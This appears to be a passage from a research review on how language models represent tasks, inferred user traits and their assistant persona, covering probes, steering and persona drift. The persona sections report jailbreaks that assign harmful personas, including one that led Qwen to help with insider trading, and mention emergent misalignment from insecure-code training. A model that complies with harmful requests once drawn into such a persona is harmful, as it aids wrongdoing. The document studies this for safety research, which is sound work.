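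Li and colleagues then looked for the later subtasks at the commas within the answer. They replaced the activation at a comma in the zero-shot run with an activation from a few-shot prompt, taken from either the answer colon or the matching comma.

| Activation copied onto the comma | Next part correct, Gemma 3 | Next part correct, Qwen3 | Any remaining part correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the answer colon | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | at most 1.4% |
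| From the matching comma | 30 to 46% | 20 to 29% | at most 1.6% |

The model evidently forms much of each subtask's representation just before it starts that part of the answer. Accuracy was still lower than when the same subtasks appeared alone, so some of the necessary information may be at the colon or elsewhere.

In a normal few-shot prompt, the model can attend to the examples again at each comma, so this decay doesn't mean that it loses the later subtasks in ordinary use. The zero-shot prompt contains no examples, so the experiment shows how little information about the later subtasks the colon holds.

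### Is the readable information inert?

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation inert in a given context if a probe can decode it but it does not causally affect the response. They gave Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models random walks over small grids or lines of everyday words, similar to the walks that Lubana and colleagues used. As the walk continued, the activations for words came to reflect the layout, with neighbouring words closer together.

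The models reliably continued the walk with a valid word when it was part of their own reply. They often failed when it was in the user's message and they had to start a new reply first, although their activations reflected the layout equally well in both cases. In another test, the walk came before a puzzle that paired words according to their positions. The words' activations reflected the layout less accurately in the puzzle, where the models needed it, than in the walk.

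Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a similar separation between attention heads. They ranked heads by how much each improved answers, and separately by how consistently each encoded a concept, such as "antonym", across open questions, multiple-choice questions and other languages. In Llama 3.1 70B, only one head was in the top 50 of both rankings. A concept's function vector from open questions was nearly orthogonal to its function vector from multiple-choice questions, so function vectors encode the format as well as the task.

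But the consistent heads could change the model's output. In one test, the model had to complete "salty →" in a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations. Adding a vector taken from these heads on French antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 54 percentage points. The function vector from the same French prompts promoted French words instead. On average, the consistent heads had weaker effects than function vectors when the formats matched, but their effects depended less on the format.

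Li and colleagues' results also blur the distinction between readable task identity and a working representation. They trained classifiers on the format tokens that showed little transfer, then tested them on the last colon. The classifiers identified every task perfectly except the list operations, where they scored 75 to 81%. Task identity therefore lies along similar directions at both kinds of token. Copying activations from the colon after "Q" onto the matching colon rarely worked, but copying them onto the last colon could partly restore a task, so the earlier colon must contain some usable information about the task. An activation copied onto the matching colon can affect the answer only if later tokens attend to it and retrieve the right part, and a zero-shot prompt may not lead them to do so.

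### Representations spread over several positions

Copying one activation can also fail because the model keeps the relevant information at several positions. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models' In-Context Learning*, studied rules that no single example can establish. In one task, the model had to answer 1 for strings of more than five characters and 0 for shorter ones. LLaMA 7B got 78% right with examples, where guessing would give 50%. A task vector from the last token gave 57%, or 61% when averaged over many prompts. Accuracy was 66% when they copied the activations at all the example answers into a prompt whose examples had random answers.

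Zheng and colleagues conclude that the rule is distributed across the answers. Their evidence is modest, since even this larger patch recovered only slightly more than half of the improvement over guessing. In a similar task with digits, the single averaged vector did slightly better than the distributed ones (62% against 60%).

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) reports a much sharper contrast. In Llama 3.2 3B, a probe at the last token of the examples identified the task with 100% accuracy in most layers. Replacing that token's activation with one from another task never changed what the model did, and setting it to zero did no harm. Replacing the activations at all the example tokens in layer 8 did change the task. When the prompt's examples repeated a word, the model produced a capitalised word instead in 96% of trials. Replacing the activations at only some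 of the roughly 19 answer tokens had little effect in the three best task pairs. The model switched to the new task in 1% of trials when seven were replaced and in 10% when ten were.

The 96% comes from a favourable pair of tasks, and the average over all 56 pairs was 17%. Adding a full stop to the capitalised answers prevented transfer between two versions of the same task, so much of what transferred seems to be the form of the answer. These results don't contradict Hendel and colleagues, because Cheng and Zhang didn't test the last token before the answer, and their prompts still contained examples of a competing task.

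They do show that an activation can seem to have no effect because other positions hold the same information. However, replacing every example token also replaces nearly all the evidence about the task. The 96% figure therefore doesn't show whether the model stores conclusions at many positions or stores none and infers the task from those tokens when it has to answer.

A single vector may also be unable to express some tasks. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like one example blended from all the others. In a simplified transformer, one example can teach only a map of the form $W = uv^\top$, whose outputs are all multiples of $u$. If the task runs in both directions, so that $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$, then $x$ and $y$ are both multiples of $u$, and we can write $y = cx$. Applying $W$ twice gives $x = c^2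 x$, so $y$ can only be $x$ or $-x$.

This predicts that task vectors should fail on most two-way tasks, and in LLaMA 7B they did. A task vector for changing lowercase letters to capitals worked 91% of the time, and one for the reverse worked 99%. When the examples mixed both directions and the model had to switch the case of each letter, it scored 100% with the examples and 55% with a task vector. The model could use both directions of the rule, so a task vector's failure doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

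Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, avoid choosing one position. They start from an exact formula for the output $u$ of any attention head when the prompt contains examples:

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here $u'$ is what the head would output if it couldn't attend to the examples, $w$ is the share of its attention that goes to other tokens, and $b$ is what it retrieves from the examples. Xiong and colleagues averaged $w$ and $b$ over several prompts and applied them in zero-shot runs, at every layer and at the question and answer tokens. Across four models and eight tasks, including math problems that require multi-step reasoning, this method recovered more of the benefit of examples overall than earlier methods with fixed vectors.

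A few layers and positions mattered most, and they differed between tasks. A search at one fixed position could therefore miss them, but this doesn't mean that the model holds the task in a steady state across the context. The term $b$ is defined as information that attention retrieves from the examples, so this method's success is better evidence that the model keeps retrieving information from the examples, or from conclusions stored beside them, as it processes the question and generates the answer.

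## The user: inferred age, background and language

A user's age, education and native language rarely change during a conversation, and a model can often predict the next text more accurately by inferring them. Linear probes can read several such attributes from a model's activations with more than 90% accuracy. But a classifier given only the text of the conversation does almost as well, because the simulated users in these experiments tend to give cues about their attributes repeatedly. Few experiments have a user give a cue once and then change the subject, and the clearest of them suggests that the model looks the cue up again when it is relevant.

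### Probes for four attributes

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wanted to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them. They looked for a "user model" inside Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. Labelled conversations with real users are scarce, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat role-play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. This produced 2,900 to 4,500 conversations for each attribute.

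Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probe. For reading probes, they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and read the activations at the end of that sentence. For control probes, they added nothing and read the activations at the end of the user's message. Reading probes were right in 94 to 98% of cases and control probes in 91 to 96%.

Both kinds of probe read one position at the end of the text, so they can't show whether the model represents the user's age anywhere else. The added sentence also makes an age the natural next word, so the model has to produce an estimate there even if it had none before.

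To steer the model, Chen and colleagues used the weights of the control probes:

$$h \leftarrow h + N w_c$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w_c$ is the probe's weight vector for the chosen group $c$, and $N$ sets the strength. They applied this at several layers while the model wrote its answer. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated the intervention on 120 requests in *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up covering several open models. The intervention changed the answers in the same way as stating the attribute in the prompt. As they gradually raised the model's representation of the user's socioeconomic status, the prices of the items it suggested changed step by step.

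### The same accuracy from wording alone

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calculated the surface-text baseline for the 2024 probes by training classifiers on the same conversations. The classifiers used only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of characters, without a language model.

| Attribute | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's |
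|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | not available |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe scores within the wording classifier's 95% confidence interval, and every control probe scores slightly below the classifier. A classifier given only the user's messages scored between 0.91 and 0.98, so the cues are in what the simulated user writes. Some of these cues come from the writing patterns of the model that generated the conversation, which is why accuracy falls in the last column.

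These results show that a probe's high accuracy isn't evidence that Llama-2-Chat infers the user's traits. The probe scores 0.98 for age, but so does a classifier based on word frequencies. Garg points out that the results also don't show that Llama-2-Chat has no model of the user. A probe could beat the wording classifiers by at most 2 to 8 percentage points, so these conversations couldn't reveal an inference even if the model made one.

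The wording classifier takes the whole conversation as input, while the probe takes only the activations at a single position, so attention must have moved the relevant information there. That information might be an estimate of the user's age, or it might be a rough summary of the vocabulary, which the probe learned to sort into age groups from its labelled examples.

A better test would use text where the cues differ from those in the training conversations. In the 2025 follow-up, a gender probe trained on synthetic conversations correctly classified 89.5% of Reddit comments by people who had reported their gender. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.76 that wording alone achieved across the two sets of synthetic conversations, because the texts were different. The follow-up reports no wording baseline for Reddit, where a phrase like "my husband" would often be enough to identify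 gender. In the 2024 study, 19 people also chatted with a prototype that displayed the model's readings, and accuracy was 78% after six turns, evidently because real users reveal less about themselves than simulated ones.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Garg's analysis doesn't undermine the steering results, because those come from changing the model's activations. Steering with these directions can affect the model's answers, but that doesn't show that the model was relying on an estimate of the user's age beforehand. Steering with a direction that encoded only the topics children like to talk about would probably also make the answers more childlike.

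Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, found that steering can add an attribute more easily than it can remove one. In some conversations, simulated users stated an attribute and then talked about interests stereotypical of another group. When the researchers steered towards the stated group, the model rated that group as the most likely one by the end of more than 77% of conversations. When users stated no attribute, the researchers steered towards "no information" to cancel the effect of the stereotypes, but the answers then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

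Removing a signal is the better test of whether the model relies on it. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tried this with film recommendations in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They compared pairs of five-turn conversations on the same topics. In one version, every user message contained a cue to the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa. In the other, neutral phrases replaced the cues. Both ended with a request for five films, and the researchers measured the difference in activations at the last token of that request.

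In five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the size of this difference tracked how much the recommendations changed, with correlations of up to 0.87. Cues that suggested a white user didn't significantly change the recommendations in any model, and there the correlation with the change in the films' plots was at most 0.34. The researchers then averaged the differences for each kind of cue, scaled the result to a unit vector $\hat d$, and removed it while the model was answering:

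$$h \leftarrow h - (h^\top \hat d)\,\hat d$$

This reduced the shift in recommendations, often more than telling the model to ignore demographics did. When a conversation contained cues to two attributes, removing the influence of only one worked for some models and attributes but not others.

The models therefore use something along these directions, but it may not be a judgement about the user. The difference contains everything the cues changed, including Kwanzaa as a topic, and a model could recommend related films without inferring anyone's race. Every message also contained a new cue, so the experiment can't show whether the effect of an earlier cue would have lasted.

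### When one user replaces another

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes how an age probe responds when a new person takes over the conversation. The researcher trained the probe on layer 20 of Llama 3.2 3B, using 600 synthetic conversations and the same kind of added sentence that Chen and colleagues used. Gemini 2.5 then wrote 96 conversations with five user messages each, the first two from a user in one age group and the last three from a user in another.

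In half of the conversations, the user announced that someone else was taking over. In one, a child who had been asking about dinosaurs said that his mother would now be using the computer. In the other half, the change was unannounced. For example, a child's questions about a teddy bear gave way to a request for a memo about project deadlines. The researcher counted how many turns passed before the probe first picked the new user's age group. After an announcement, the probe picked it almost immediately. Without one, it took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new user's age.

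We would expect such a fast response if the model estimated the age from recent cues each time. We would also expect it if the model stored an estimate and revised it sensibly, since a memo about project deadlines is strong evidence that the child has left. In either case, the old estimate remains at the child's messages, and the model only has to favour the newer evidence.

The probe may also have influenced the timing. It detected switches to an adolescent user immediately, even when they were unannounced. In one conversation that switched from a child to an adult, its output was still "adolescent" at the seventh message. The probe may classify a mixture of childish and adult cues as adolescent, which would make a switch to an adolescent seem especially fast.

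A probe's reading of the user can also change when the user has not changed. In one of Neplenbroek and colleagues' examples, a man states his gender and then talks about clothing design, and Gemma 2 9B infers that he is a woman. Across such conversations, the probe predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B. For some groups of users in Gemma, such as those who had introduced themselves as white, it predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one.

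An ideal observer would seldom make this mistake. Suppose a plain statement puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 that the user is a man, and each of six stereotypically female interests then doubles the odds of a woman. Together the interests shift the odds by a factor of 64, which still leaves about 16 to 1 in favour of a man. Later cues seem to affect the readings in these models too much. This counts against the idea that the model stores the user's statement and protects it from weaker evidence, although the probe might also be failing to separate the user's gender from the gender associated with the topic.

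The models' replies do not reliably reflect these readings. When the researcher asked Llama 3.2 3B directly for the user's age group, it overwhelmingly answered "child", regardless of the conversation. Steering it towards the correct group made its answers more accurate. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that after conversations that contained stereotypical content but did not state the user's group, models mentioned the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers to direct questions. Yet the probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones.

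### A native language named before the model switched to it

Early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user in distress wrote entirely in English and the model replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, investigated this with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models trained to describe an activation in words and rebuild it from the description. The explanations suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was really a native Russian speaker.

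The word "vodka" in the prompt does not seem to explain the model's switch to Russian. References to Russian appeared in the explanations before that word did, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers then searched for language names in the explanations for five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, references to the language the model would switch to appeared repeatedly, starting well before the model's first word in that language. References to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

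Because the idea was persistent and often appeared before any plausible cue, the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They guessed that someone had translated the prompts of some foreign-language examples into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for signs of the user's "real" language in English text. The researchers later found such pairs in the training data.

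The inferred language is this section's best example of an assessment that shows up throughout a context. The NLA explains each activation separately, so the persistence can't come from memory in the NLA, whereas a Persistent SAE's running state could create it. NLAs do invent details, but a claim that recurs across many tokens is more likely to be true, and random invention wouldn't keep producing the right language. It also makes sense that the model would infer the language early. In the faulty examples, the original language determined nearly every word of the response, so errors in predicting the response would have trained the model to look for the language while reading the prompt.

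The model may still have recognised cues afresh each time, since a translated prompt can contain slightly foreign phrasing in every sentence. The researchers also chose these transcripts because the model had switched languages in them, so we don't know how often the explanations name a foreign language when the model answers in English. They replaced "vodka" in the text, but to show that the model's representation of Russian caused the switch, they would have had to remove that representation from the activations and check whether the model answered in English.

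### Revealing an attribute once

To tell whether a model stores an assessment of the user or rereads the cues each time, researchers need conversations in which the cues stop. Neplenbroek and colleagues came close to this with simulated users who stated an attribute in a short greeting, for example that they were 16 years old. The users then made six rounds of requests about things with no stereotypical associations, such as bread, water and watching films. Probe accuracy stayed above 90% for all four attributes in Llama but fell to 67% for age in OLMo 2 7B.

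The information therefore remained available after six rounds, at least in Llama. But the researchers inserted "I think the age of this user is" before each reading, which could have prompted the model to look up the introduction. The models also wrote their own replies, which might have mentioned the user's age or been suited to a teenager, so the later text may not have been entirely neutral.

*(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) goes further by blocking attention. In this experiment, a simulated user of Qwen3 8B first implied that they believed, disbelieved or were unsure about one of 121 claims, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. Three to six turns on unrelated topics followed, then a neutral question about the original subject. A probe at the last token of that question identified the user's belief 81.7% of the time for claims outside its training set.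 A classifier using only the wording scored 57.9%, and guessing would be right about a third of the time. Before the change of subject, the probe had scored 93.1% and the wording classifier 86.4%, so the unrelated turns made wording alone much less informative.

The researcher then stopped the last token from attending to the words that had implied the belief, at every layer, and trained new probes. Accuracy fell to 38–40%. A probe for whether the claim was actually true stayed above 80%, so the block hadn't damaged the activations in general. The tokens in the unrelated turns could still attend to the opening message, so if they had kept the belief active, it should have reached the last token through them. This result is evidence against continuous presence, at least for this kind of information in a model of this size.

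The blocking experiment can't show whether the model retrieved a stored conclusion or recomputed it, because the blocked words contained both the clues and any conclusion the model had stored there. A belief about the Great Wall is also much narrower than a profession and has little bearing on most other topics. The directions for beliefs about different claims had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.15, and steering along them had no reliable effect. A model might treat a broad attribute such as age differently.

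A full version of the design would start with the paired nurse and florist transcripts. The cake passage is worded identically in both, so a classifier that saw only that passage would be right exactly half the time. A probe could read the profession at every token of the passage without an added sentence. At the end, the user would ask about the painkiller, and the researcher would run the model twice, once normally and once while blocking attention from the question and answer to the opening message. The probe's readings and the model's answer together would give four possible outcomes.

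| Profession readable in the cake passage? | Does the answer still depend on the profession after the block? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model carried the profession through the passage and used it |
| Yes | No | The passage contains the information, but the answer relies on the opening message |
| No | No | The model looked up the opening message when it needed the profession |
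| No | Yes | The model stored the profession later in a form or place that the probe misses |

The block should leave the stored keys and values unchanged, so that what the model computed earlier remains available. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) uses such a mask in its experiments on cached text. It also applies the mask to an unrelated passage of equal length, which shows how much damage comes from blocking any text.

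To tell retrieval from recomputation, the researcher could use the version in which the nurse only mentions hanging drips, and block only those words, leaving the end of her message visible. If the answer still suited a nurse, the model must have stored its conclusion after the clue, as Li found with fields in a prompt. Testing only one storage position would be risky. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that when users shared a fact about themselves and the model filled in a biographical summary, its inferences about the user weren't stored at a fixed token position.

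*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different cues to the same group change a model's behaviour in different ways. A probe meant to detect that the user is a nurse, but trained only on mentions of IV drips, might detect text about hospitals instead. Researchers should therefore train the probe on some cues and test it on others, such as the user saying they are a nurse or asking about a nursing exam.

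The same design could test whether the model updates its inference when the user changes. Halfway through the cake passage, the nurse could say that her flatmate, a florist, is taking over, and the neutral text would then continue. In the experiment with changing users, each new user kept supplying cues, so the readings could follow the text. Here the neutral text would supply none, so the reading could stay on "florist" only if the model kept using the announcement.

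## The persona: drift away from the default assistant

A chat model has to determine which character it is playing, as well as who the user is. In pretraining it learns to continue text by many kinds of speaker, and developers then train it to answer as one of them, a helpful AI assistant. This character, or persona, is a good candidate for slowly varying state because it affects almost every word of a reply and normally stays the same during a conversation. Researchers have found a direction that tracks the persona, and in some conversations the average reading along it moves away from the assistant over many turns. But most of this movement seems to follow the messages, and the reading doesn't appear to persist while the model processes the user's text.

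### Computing the Assistant Axis

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a character trait, such as sycophancy. To find one, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (*Persona Vectors*, 2025) averaged the activations over replies that showed the trait, then subtracted the average over replies to prompts that discouraged it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) extended this method from single traits to whole characters.

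They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answered 240 questions under five different prompts for each role. A judge model discarded the replies that didn't express the role. For each remaining role $k$, Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the replies to get a role vector $\bar h_k$. They also averaged the activations over replies in which the model answered as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between this default and the mean of the $K$ roles that the model played fully:

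$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar h_k$$

The higher the projection onto $v$, the more the activations resemble those of the default assistant rather than those of other characters.

Lu and colleagues found nearly the same axis without using the default assistant, by running PCA on the role vectors. Between 4 and 19 components captured 70% of the variance, depending on the model. The first component had evaluators and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other, and the default assistant lay close to the evaluators' end. This component's cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means for other models, because the first component won't always separate the assistant from other roles. It didn't do so clearly in Llama 3.1 70B.

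Steering the models along the axis also changes their behaviour. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger, it normally gave its name as Qwen and called itself a language model. After the researchers steered it away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Steering towards the assistant made the models less likely to comply with jailbreaks, prompts that here tried to get around the models' safeguards by assigning them a harmful persona.

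### Drift in long conversations

Li, Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that models given a persona in the system prompt, the instructions before the first message, drift from it within eight rounds of conversation. Their proposed explanation, as *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises it, is attention decay, in which the growing conversation gradually outweighs the prompt. This can't explain drift from the default assistant in Lu and colleagues' conversations, because their models had no system prompt.

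Lu and colleagues compared four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy and philosophical discussion of AI. For each kind, they wrote five user backgrounds and generated 20 topics per background, which gave 100 conversations. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the user in separate runs, for up to 15 turns per conversation. For each turn, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of the reply and over all the conversations that reached that turn.

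In coding and writing conversations, the projections mostly stayed in the assistant's normal range, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users asked for particular creative voices. In therapy and philosophy conversations, all three models moved away from the assistant, whichever model played the user. This drift can matter for safety. When the researchers had models play a role and then made a harmful request, a first reply further from the assistant predicted more harmful answers (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Models playing a demon complied more often than models playing an angel, although the two roles are similarly far from the assistant.

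The assistant persona isn't always as stable during coding as these results suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, some with thousands of steps. They copied sessions at several points and asked the model unrelated questions, such as what its favourite programming language was. After a long session, a model that would normally say it had no preferences might answer "Python". On a 0-to-3 scale of how assistant-like the answers were, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after one representative session than after meaningless text of the same length.

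This drift often appeared by the first point Ding and colleagues measured and then stayed about the same. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had a comparable effect, so the drift doesn't depend on the history of a particular session. One short exchange that restated the assistant's role and demonstrated the expected style reversed the drift in nearly all the models they tested. Ding and colleagues measured answers, not activations, but a persona that shifts early and resets this easily doesn't look like a state that builds up over hours.

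### Momentum or a response to the latest message

Each reply might start from the previous reply's position on the axis, with the latest message shifting it only slightly, or each message might set the position afresh. Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, vectors that summarise a text's meaning. These embeddings explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in how far that position had moved since the previous reply.

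A calculation shows why this counts against momentum. Suppose the projection at turn $t$ is $p_t = a\,p_{t-1} + u_t$, where $u_t$ is the effect of the latest message and $a$ is the share of the previous projection that persists. The table gives the percentage of the variance in $p_t$ that the latest message would explain if the embedding captured its effect perfectly.

| Case | Variance explained in the projection | Variance explained in its change |
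|---|---|---|
| No momentum ($a=0$), unrelated messages | 100% | 50% |
| No momentum, successive effects correlated at 0.8 | 100% | 10% |
| Strong momentum ($a=0.9$), unrelated messages | 19% | 95% |
| Strong momentum, successive effects correlated at 0.8 | 39% | 68% |
| Measured by Lu and colleagues | 53–77% | 10% |

If the persona had strong momentum, the latest message should predict the change in the projection better than it predicts the projection itself. Lu and colleagues found that it predicts the projection better. Its weak prediction of the change is easy to explain without momentum, because successive messages in a therapy conversation tend to be alike.

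However, the embeddings also encode the kind of conversation, which probably explains some of their success. The simulated users were replying to what the model had just said, so their messages contained traces of its earlier persona. A cleaner test would give a model the same final message after different histories.

One conversation suggests that history has some influence. A jailbreak had Qwen play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen's projection fell when the user asked about the broker's background and rose when the user asked for explanations of ordinary topics. One ordinary question wasn't enough to return the projection to the assistant's range, but several were. Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests.

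### Attractor states

A conversation can drift steadily even if nothing inside the model sustains the drift, because each reply influences the next message. If a user responds to a slightly mystical reply with a more mystical question, the drift continues through the transcript. The effect should be strongest when both speakers are models.

Conversations between models often end in an attractor state, a pattern of behaviour that the models settle into from different starting points. In 2025 Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" attractor in conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. More than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols (recounted in Ko and Geiping, 2026, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*). This may have happened because each copy matched the other's positive tone and slightly amplified it.

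Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both speakers were copies of the same model, the embeddings of their replies began in a region shared across models and ended in a region characteristic of that model. For every model, the mean squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of its own endpoints. The models still ended in separate regions when the researchers removed the opposing sides of the debate. Selected debates also ended in similar regions when repeated with new random seeds.

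When different models debated, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, which picked up habits such as commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. These results come from the text of the replies, so they don't show that either model carried a persona in its activations.

*Drift No More?* (2025) describes how drift can level off with the equation

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

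where $D_t$ is how far a model's behaviour diverges from a reference model at turn $t$, $g_t$ is a systematic bias, $\eta_t$ is bounded noise and $\delta_t$ is the effect of reminders. If $g_t$ pulls large divergences back, $D_t$ fluctuates around a stable level, as the researchers observed. The equation includes the previous value, but a model that responded only to the latest message would also fluctuate around a stable level if the messages stayed similar. Bounded drift is therefore no evidence of a carried persona.

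### The persona between and within replies

Averages over whole replies also can't show whether the persona is present while the model reads the user's messages. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, examined this in two preliminary experiments on Qwen 3 32B. They used a conversation from Lu and colleagues in which the user gradually gets the model to describe itself as conscious. They call this persona Aura.

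In the first experiment, Beckmann and Butlin held the projection near the assistant's end of the axis only while the model was writing its replies. This stopped the replies from drifting towards Aura, but the projections at the tokens of the user's messages were nearly the same with and without the intervention. The projection at those tokens seems to depend on what the user wrote and not on which persona spoke last. They suggest that the model reuses the axis there to represent the user. This is evidence against the persona being continuously present along this axis, although the model could hold it along another direction while it reads.

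In the second experiment, after the model had read the Aura conversation, they shifted the key-value cache entries at the assistant's tokens towards the assistant persona by about 15%, in layers 32 to 47. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited model always called itself a "language model". On 12 other questions, the average score for Aura-like answers fell from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9.

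The words of the conversation were the same in both versions, so the model can't have been rebuilding its persona from the wording alone. This fits retrieval on demand, since the persona seems to disappear during the user's messages and return through attention to earlier replies. But changing what attention retrieves also indirectly steers the new reply, and steering can change a reply even along a direction the model wasn't relying on. The evidence also comes from only one conversation with one model.

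The persona can also vary within a reply. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) used SAEs to compare Gemma 3 4B answering as itself, playing four characters and writing stories. Two features in an early layer helped determine whether the model spoke as a character or as an assistant describing one. The first was active on 1 to 3% of tokens, mainly at the line break just before a reply. The second stayed active over continuous stretches of a character's speech, which made up 21 to 43% of tokens. As with turn-averaged SAEs, averaging over a reply hides such differences, so turn-level drift isn't evidence of a state at every token. The average could fall because a larger share of the reply is in character.

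The assistant persona stayed active when the model played a character. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for all four characters, who included a factory robot and a dog. Features for the assistant's traits were almost absent when the model wrote stories. The second of the two immersion features also appeared in 4% of ordinary assistant samples, and in 23% of those where the user expressed stress. In longer emotional conversations, Gemma entered this immersed mode immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns.

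Conversely, a persona could be present at every token without any memory of the conversation. Training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can make it behave maliciously in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Beckmann and Butlin point out that such training can amount to adding a constant vector along a persona direction. The shift would then come from the model's weights and be present before the user had written anything.

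### When the persona's instructions disappear

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) uses a software fault to separate a persona's instructions from the conversation. "Paul", an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, had started to refer to Paul as someone else. The software included the persona in the system prompt when a session began but omitted it when the session resumed, although the earlier messages remained. The model therefore reprocessed those messages without the persona instructions and could recover the persona only from the conversation.

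Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault in sessions that contained automated status checks. In 37 of 40 sessions, the model made an error, such as treating a message to Paul as someone else's conversation. None of 20 sessions failed when the persona was in every prompt. All ten sessions with a single status check failed, and adding more checks didn't increase the failure rate. But after a persona-rich exchange with a human, the model never treated Paul as someone else in 20 sessions without the persona in the prompt. The conversation could therefore sustain the persona, but only if it contained enough evidence of who was speaking.

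Some sessions seemed to recover after the user objected. In 18 of these, Fraile Navarro asked the model whom the user was talking to. Under a revised scoring scheme, the model identified itself primarily as Paul in only one of the 18, but in all 17 sessions that had kept the prompt. The context still contained information about Paul, but this no longer determined which character the model spoke as. This resembles the difference between a readable task and a working representation of it, although Fraile Navarro studied only replies, not activations.

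### How a persona changes an answer

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Isaac Kauvar examined how a persona affects a single answer. The system prompt described Claude Haiku 3.5 as a preschool student, and the user asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It answered correctly when the system prompt described it as a graduate student, and when there was no system prompt.

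Kauvar used an attribution graph, a map of how features contribute to an output. Features for preschool students activated features for young children, which activated features for a child speaking and for the assistant playing a role. These strengthened the features behind "I don't know". A feature for hard problems also contributed. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which the preschooler persona answered, so the persona's effect depended on the question. When Kauvar amplified the first preschool feature at every position in a prompt asking the model's age, the model answered that it was five.

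This preliminary study covers one short prompt that states the persona just before the question. It shows how a persona can influence an answer, but the model could have retrieved "preschool student" only when it needed to reply.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues' method for preventing drift, activation capping, sets a minimum for the projection onto the Assistant Axis. At each chosen layer, it replaces the activation $h$ with

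$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the minimum. The method first computes the projection $\langle h, v\rangle$ and subtracts $\tau$. If the result is positive, the activation stays the same. If it is negative, the method adds just enough of $v$ to raise the projection to $\tau$. With a minimum of 10, for example, a projection of 14 stays at 14 and a projection of 6 becomes 10. Ordinary steering would add the same amount to both.

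Lu and colleagues set the minimum at the 25th percentile of the projections of 912,000 replies by the default assistant and other characters. That value was close to the assistant's average. They applied the cap at every token in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the middle to late part of the network.

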